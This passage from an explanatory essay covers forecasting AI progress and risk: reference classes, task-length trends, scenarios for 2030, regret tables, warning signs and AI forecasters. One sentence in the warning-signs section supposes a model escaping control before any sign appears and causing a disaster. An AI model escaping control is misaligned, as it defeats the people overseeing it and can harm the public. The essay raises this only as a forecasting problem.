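A government cannot use the range to decide whether the $500 billion restriction is worthwhile, because the 5% threshold lies inside it. The range is also not a confidence interval, which would have a known chance of containing the true value. Freitas-Groff chose the classes himself, and another researcher could reasonably add some or leave some out.

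### Belief, comparison and justification

People use these probabilities to state what they believe, to compare their views with other people's, and to justify costly rules. Hickman's argument about clarity is strongest for the first use. A researcher who says "10%" tells listeners more than one who says "a real possibility", and doesn't need a reference class to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this, although they would want the researcher to explain where the number came from.

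Numbers also help people compare views, as long as everyone answers the same question. The XPT's figures showed that its two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after AGI, which would have been hard to discover from words alone. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change the interviewees' estimates of extinction risk, and came up with 75. Such comparisons don't require accurate estimates, so the difficulty of scoring forecasts of rare events does little to undermine them. A bigger problem is that even good questions may narrow disagreements only slightly, as the sceptics and the concerned group found.

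Narayanan and Kapoor's objections matter most when a government uses a number to justify a costly rule. A sceptical company or citizen has no reason to accept an estimate of 10% just because the government states it clearly or revises it in public. The points about ignorance and implied decisions still apply to such rules, because they show that a government has no better basis for assuming the risk is negligible, but they do not provide an estimate that sceptics have reason to accept.

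A government can still defend a rule that would be worthwhile at every probability people seriously propose. If requiring reports of dangerous AI incidents were worth the burden even at a risk of 1 in 10,000, a government could do it without settling whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such policies, which help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways added that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high, and a reporting requirement might do very little in that case. A ban on training more capable models would be burdensome enough that the decision could depend on which estimate a government believes.

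## How to forecast with and without a reliable basis

A government choosing between a light rule and a ban must act before anyone can determine the probabilities. Most practical questions about AI have some parts with a reliable basis for forecasting and some without, and forecasters can still help by separating the two.

### Splitting the question

The question "will AI do most paid software work by 2030?" first needs a definition of "most." Measured by lines of code, the answer is already yes at some companies, such as Google DeepMind, although people still steer or contribute to most of the changes. Working time is a better measure. By that measure, the answer would count as yes if, by the end of 2030, AI does the tasks that filled more than half of programmers' paid hours in 2025, without close supervision.

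| What has to happen | Available basis | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Models reliably complete software tasks that take a person a month | A measured trend in task length | Extrapolate, and allow for a break in the trend |
| Success on test tasks carries over to ordinary paid work | A few comparisons and no theory | Give a range of probabilities |
| Companies hand over most of the work by the end of 2030 | Earlier changes in tools and workplaces | Use reference classes |

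Each probability should assume that the conditions above it hold. If a forecaster gives the three conditions 80%, 50% and 40% on that basis, the combined probability is 16%. A long list of conditions can make the estimate too low, because each one lowers it even if the outcome could happen another way. For instance, companies might give models work in small pieces, so that no model has to manage a month-long task. The forecaster should look for such routes and add their probability.

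Some AI forecasting systems also work by splitting questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and answered 7%, because researchers would have to deal with more than 200 viruses and finish their trials in time, and people would have to bother with a treatment for a mild illness, all before 2040. A second AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since all three probably relied on the same history of failed vaccines.

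### Where precedents exist

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on decision-making. The members expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a colleague how similar projects had gone. About 40% of the teams had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The colleague knew this, but he too had estimated about two years because he had been thinking only about their own project. The team took eight years to finish the book.

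Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a remedy in 1979 that forecasters now call reference class forecasting. The forecaster looks up how similar cases turned out, and only then considers what is special about the new one. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a rule for budgets. In 2004 he helped write guidance for the British Department for Transport that used overruns on earlier rail projects to adjust the estimates for new ones. A rail planner who would accept a 50% chance of overspending had to add 40% to the original estimate, and one who would accept only a 20% chance had to add 57%.

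Forecasters should choose the reference class before seeing its figures, because otherwise they can pick one that supports what they already expect. In the software example, someone who expects companies to hand over work slowly could cite electricity, which took 37 years from 1882 to supply just over half of American factory power. Someone who expects a fast handover could cite Fortran, an early programming language that automated much of the work of writing machine instructions. IBM released it in 1957, and a year later a survey of 26 computer centres found that more than half used it for most of their problems. It is safer to write down a rule for which cases count, such as "tools that took over part of a skilled job inside companies", and then collect every case that fits.

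Using several classes also shows how much the forecast depends on which class is chosen. Outsourcing may be a closer match than electricity or Fortran, because a company that outsources programming hands whole tasks to people it can't watch. The forecaster can be fairly confident if the classes agree, but if they differ as much as electricity and Fortran do, the forecast should cover both.

The last step is to adjust for known differences. Kahneman and Tversky suggested moving from the class average towards the forecaster's own estimate, but only as far as past accuracy justifies:

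adjusted estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between earlier estimates of this kind and the actual outcomes, so 0 means the estimates were useless and 1 means they tracked the outcomes perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies in the chosen class took an average of eight years to hand over most of the work once a tool was good enough. A manager expects two years this time, because AI agents can help install themselves. If r is 0.3, the adjusted estimate is 8 + 0.3 × (2 − 8) = 6.2 years. If r is 0.7, it is 3.8 years. A handover that began in 2028 would miss the deadline in both cases, but it would easily meet the deadline if the chosen class consisted of cases like Fortran. A range of 20% to 60% for this condition seems defensible.

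Laws and public opinion will also affect the handover. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who have forecast AI's capabilities very well have a worse record on politics, the economy and culture. So a forecaster who was right about benchmarks deserves less trust on laws and public opinion than on capabilities.

### Where there is only a trend

METR has measured a trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, but there is no good set of precedents for it. The AI Futures Project still considers this measure, called the time horizon, the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when coding will be automated, despite its flaws. But the group has to guess how long a horizon would be enough. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed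 him. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, which brings the date forward by about six months at METR's latest rate.

For the software question, suppose models must succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 hours. If the success rate falls with task length as in the earlier example of METR's curve, the 50% horizon would have to reach about 750 hours. Leading models were at about 40 hours in November 2026, so they need 4.2 more doublings. They would get there in early 2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in spring 2029 if each takes seven months.

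Forecasters should keep such extrapolations short and update them often. The range of predicted values has to widen quickly for later years, because an error in the estimated growth rate adds up every year. A one-year forecast updated every six months is more useful than a single forecast for 2030, and it builds a record that others can check.

Even a wider range may assume that the trend will continue, so the forecaster should separately state how likely the trend is to break. If that chance is 20% a year, the trend has a 75% chance of lasting until early 2028, a 58% chance of lasting until spring 2029, and about a 40% chance of lasting until the end of 2030. A break might only delay the 750-hour mark, or might bring it forward, so the chance of reaching it in time is higher than these figures. A reasonable estimate for this condition is 60% to 90%.

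Nobody has counted how often such trends break, so the 20% is a judgement, but stating it lets a critic substitute 10% or 40% and see how much the answer changes.

### Where there is neither

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations where people can calculate a probability or estimate it from how often something happened in similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unlike past cases to be grouped with them. Researchers now call it "deep uncertainty" when people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes.

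Two urns illustrate the difference. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Someone might put the chance of drawing red at 50% for both, but this describes the contents of the first urn, while for the second it only reflects having no reason to prefer either colour. Giving a range makes the difference visible, because the chance is exactly 50% for the first urn and could be anything from 0 to 100% for the second.

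The question of whether success on tests will carry over to ordinary software work is closer to the second urn. Naam compared METR's scale with employees' real tasks and found a very large gap, which also seemed to be changing. One reasonable person could put the chance of carry-over at 30% and another at 80%. Combined with the ranges for the other two conditions, this puts the probability that all three hold between about 4% (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2) and about 43% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6).

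Even a range this wide is enough to make some decisions. A university that would close its programming degree only if the probability were above 60% can keep it open. If it would add a course on supervising AI at anything above 3%, it should do so. A city that would build a retraining centre at 20% can't decide yet, but it can see which evidence would help. If experiments showed that the chance of carry-over was only 30%, the top of the range would fall to 16% and the city could drop the plan.

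A conditional forecast is an estimate of what is likely if something else happens first. If models complete month-long tasks reliably in time, the chance that AI will do most software work by the end of 2030 is between 6% and 48%. People who disagree about the trend in task length can still discuss that forecast, and they can revise the overall estimate as soon as the condition is met or fails. But nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met.

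### Four scenarios for 2030

A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for people to test a plan against it. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four scenarios for AI in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They reviewed the research, extrapolated trends and interviewed nine experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

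| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software task completed half the time in mid-2030 | What people still do | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at double the 2025 level | 4 hours | Give detailed prompts and context, and check the work | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Define the tasks and review important decisions | Discovery of antibiotics |
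| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Set general directions and limits | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | More than a month | Collaborate where necessary | Cost of DNA sequencing |

Hobbs and colleagues gave the scenarios no probabilities, because they thought the evidence was too uncertain. The experts mostly expected slower or continued progress by 2030, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

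The paper uses evidence up to October 2025, and its figures quickly became outdated. Leading models reached about 40 hours in November 2026, ten times the level at which they stall in the first scenario. They had also passed the slow scenario's level of two days if that means 16 working hours, or nearly reached it if it means 48 clock hours, more than three years early. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could still advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, so a planner should keep the stalled scenario but raise the level at which progress stalls.

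Leaving out probabilities avoids figures that nobody could justify, but readers may treat the four scenarios as equally likely or assume that the middle ones are safest. The historical comparisons can't correct this, because Hobbs and colleagues chose each one to fit its scenario. For example, antibiotic discovery shows that a rapid advance can slow down, but not how often that happens.

The paper also describes eight variations in which some abilities advance faster than others. In "Forgetful AI", models become good at planning and creative work but cannot retain what they learn on the job. Such a model might write an excellent program and then have to be told again how the company's systems work. That would be a serious obstacle to replacing programmers, and a forecaster who looked only at task length could miss it.

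The British government has published five AI scenarios. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that they range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the Government Office for Science, presents them as a shared starting point for all departments. This could prevent one ministry from planning for a stall while another plans for a take-off.

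The economist Tim Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that much of the value of scenario planning comes from bringing experts and decision-makers together to think in a structured way. Officials who only read the finished scenarios miss that benefit.

### Choosing a policy without a probability

*AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*, which accompanied an earlier set of British scenarios, describes scenarios as a way to find a course of action that holds up under many conditions. Robust decision-making, a method RAND Corporation researchers developed, has the same aim. Analysts test a plan against many futures, look for those in which it fails badly, and change the plan to fix the worst failures.

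A regret table is a simple way to start. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. Suppose a government wants to help programmers whose work AI takes over. The table gives each policy's total cost in billions of dollars, including harm to workers, with the regret in brackets. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Progress stalls | Progress is steady | Progress is faster | Largest regret |
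|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 8 (3) | 30 (18) | 18 |
| Small retraining programme that can grow | 2 (2) | 5 (0) | 16 (4) | 4 |
| Large programme now | 10 (10) | 10 (5) | 12 (0) | 10 |

If progress is faster, the large programme costs the least, at $12 billion. Waiting costs $30 billion, so its regret is $18 billion. The small programme is the best choice in only one of the three futures, but it never costs more than $4 billion above the best choice.

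The same table shows which disagreements about probability matter. Waiting has the lowest average cost only if the chance of a stall is above 60%, and the large programme does only if the chance of faster progress is above 56%. An official who puts the chance of faster progress at 10% and another who puts it at 50% could therefore both support the small programme, as long as neither puts the chance of a stall above 60%.

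The result depends on the cost estimates and the choice of scenarios. If the government could not expand the small programme quickly enough, its cost under faster progress might be $23 billion instead of $16 billion. Its largest regret would then be $11 billion, and the large programme would be the better choice. An AI catastrophe would cost so much that including one as a scenario could determine the result, however unlikely it was. That brings back the dispute over whether anyone can put a number on that risk.

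### Warning signs

The small programme works only if the government expands it in time. Officials can agree in advance on warning signs and on what they will do when each one appears, so they don't have to predict when expansion will be needed. The planners of London's flood defences did this in the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. They tied decisions about raising or replacing barriers to measurements such as the sea level, so work starts earlier if the sea rises faster than expected.

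A warning sign has to appear early enough for the action to take effect. If a measure grows by steady doubling, then

trigger level = level at which harm begins ÷ 2^(time needed to act ÷ doubling time)

Suppose programmers start losing work in large numbers when the 50% time horizon reaches 750 hours, and that expanding the programme takes a year. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about tenfold in that year, so the expansion should start when the horizon reaches 75 hours. Leading models would reach that within about four months of November 2026. With a doubling time of seven months, the expansion could start at about 230 hours, but it is safer to plan for the faster rate.

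One measure is rarely enough, since a benchmark can rise without affecting anyone's job. The thresholds in this table are also invented.

| Warning sign | Threshold | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|
| Software task length at 50% success | 75 hours | Draft the larger programme and recruit teachers |
| Hiring of young programmers, compared with hiring in less exposed jobs | 25% lower for six months | Release the money |
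| Code changes that need no human contribution | More than half at three large companies | Open the programme to experienced programmers |

The actions start small and become more demanding as the evidence gets stronger. Someone must be responsible for checking the measurements, and anyone who changes a threshold should have to explain why publicly. Otherwise, officials can easily decide that a sign doesn't count once it appears.

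Critics object that the signs may come too late. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 70% within eight months in 2026, faster than most governments can set up a programme. Employment statistics appear months after the events they describe, and companies may have more capable models than those they have released. There could also be no clear sign that a model will escape control before it does so and causes a disaster.

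The usual reply is to act on earlier and weaker signs and accept some false alarms. If preparing costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm when the alarm is real, the government comes out ahead as long as more than one alarm in ten is real. Having the law and the budget ready might also cut the time needed to expand the programme from a year to three months, and the trigger could then rise from 75 hours to about 420. Predicting a date does not avoid these problems, because a government that waits for 2030 will act even later if the change comes in 2028.

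This reply works well for retraining, where a delay causes expense and hardship but leaves time to recover. It is much weaker for sudden, irreversible harm. Safeguards against such harm have to be in place before any warning sign appears, and they must be justified by how bad the outcome would be and how much they cost.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently become about as good as skilled people at forecasting ordinary events. Most of the evidence comes from two ongoing comparisons. One is ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute test that combines questions about data series, such as prices and economic statistics, with questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.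 The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

By October the best AI system scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9, according to Harford. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. Someone who always said 50% would score 50, and a perfect forecaster would score 100, so both people and machines are still far from perfect. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, which is a Brier score of about 0.097.

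Metaculus runs the other comparison, a series of tournaments. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

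The Metaculus result is stronger than the ForecastBench result because the people and the machines answered the same questions. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI answers to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, can be answered largely from existing data. It also raises the possibility that the AI systems mostly repackage market prices rather than make their own forecasts. Good Judgment has a reason to be critical because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the objections are reasonable.

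Other claims of parity come from tests on events that had already happened, where a system may find the answer during its research. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviewed 11 analyses and concluded that every claim it examined could still be due to such leaks or to chance. The Metaculus tournaments reduce the risk of leaks by asking about events that have not happened yet.

Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, attributes AI forecasters' success mainly to speed. He works with Preseen, a company that makes them. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For a question about an Ethiopian election, Preseen's system read the results in Amharic from the election board's documents. People often rely on judgement because they lack the time to look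 up base rates, and a model can look up nearly all of them.

This is a large advantage where records exist. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters think AI does well on questions with plenty of data and struggles with geopolitical judgement where data are sparse. Sempere (2023) warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Neither 2026 comparison tested forecasts for 2035 or 2050.

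### Questions that remain untested

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026), which draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes three kinds of question on which AI forecasters have not yet proved themselves. These are the kinds that matter most for AI policy.

When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The researchers expected the systems to improve gradually and thought they were still behind top superforecasters, but would not guess how they compared with an average intelligent person.

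Causal questions are about what difference an action would make. Alexander's example is whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. Voters may choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a correct "yes" would not show that the Democrats caused the bad economy. A forecaster can reduce this problem by holding other conditions fixed, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel to forecast but manageable for a machine.

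The answers are hard to check because nobody can rerun an election. The institute is testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to measure the effect. Success would show that a system can separate causes from coincidences in the game. Real governments don't follow written rules like the game's, so the result would apply to them only partly.

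Alexander's remaining kind is AI progress itself, where people and machines with excellent records on other topics have repeatedly underestimated it. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, and AI did solve one. Alexander notes that some experts don't think forecasters are especially weak at predicting AI. A few misses with a common cause are limited evidence of such a weakness, but they are a good reason not to assume that skill at forecasting elections carries over to AI.

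Splitting a question lets different forecasters handle different parts. An AI system could estimate the chance that a government will pass a particular law by 2028, while people with a good record of forecasting benchmark results estimate task length. Someone still has to answer the conditional question of how the parts affect each other.

### Can a better forecaster replace missing evidence?

Part of any forecast's error comes from chance and part from ignorance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts sports, whose organisers try to keep results uncertain, with the question of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Little of the uncertainty about jobs may be due to chance, so someone who fully understood AI and economics might answer that question almost perfectly. If so, much better forecasters could greatly reduce the error.

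Whether they could do so soon depends on what kind of evidence is missing. Some of it exists, but nobody has collected it. An AI system could go through the history of hundreds of technologies and count how often steady progress stopped, or how often engineers found a new method when an old one reached its limits. That would replace the invented 20% in the software example with a base rate, and it may be the most useful thing AI forecasters could do for such questions.

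Other evidence requires an experiment rather than more reading. For example, a company can measure how well next year's models handle ordinary software work by giving them a sample of real tasks and counting the successes. A good forecaster can identify which experiment would change the forecast most.

Some evidence that forecasters need does not exist yet. They cannot learn from records of past training runs whether a method that nobody has invented will work. Popper's argument implies that a system intelligent enough to work that out would be making the discovery, and its forecast would come true partly because of its own research. The outcome also depends on choices that governments and companies have not yet made, and reading the forecast may change what they choose.

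A more accurate probability may also be of limited use by itself. De Neufville points out that decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less so. AI systems can examine hundreds of alternatives with little effort, which could make scenarios and warning signs much more detailed. But those alternatives are conditional and causal forecasts, so planners should treat them as suggestions to check until the institute's tests are complete.
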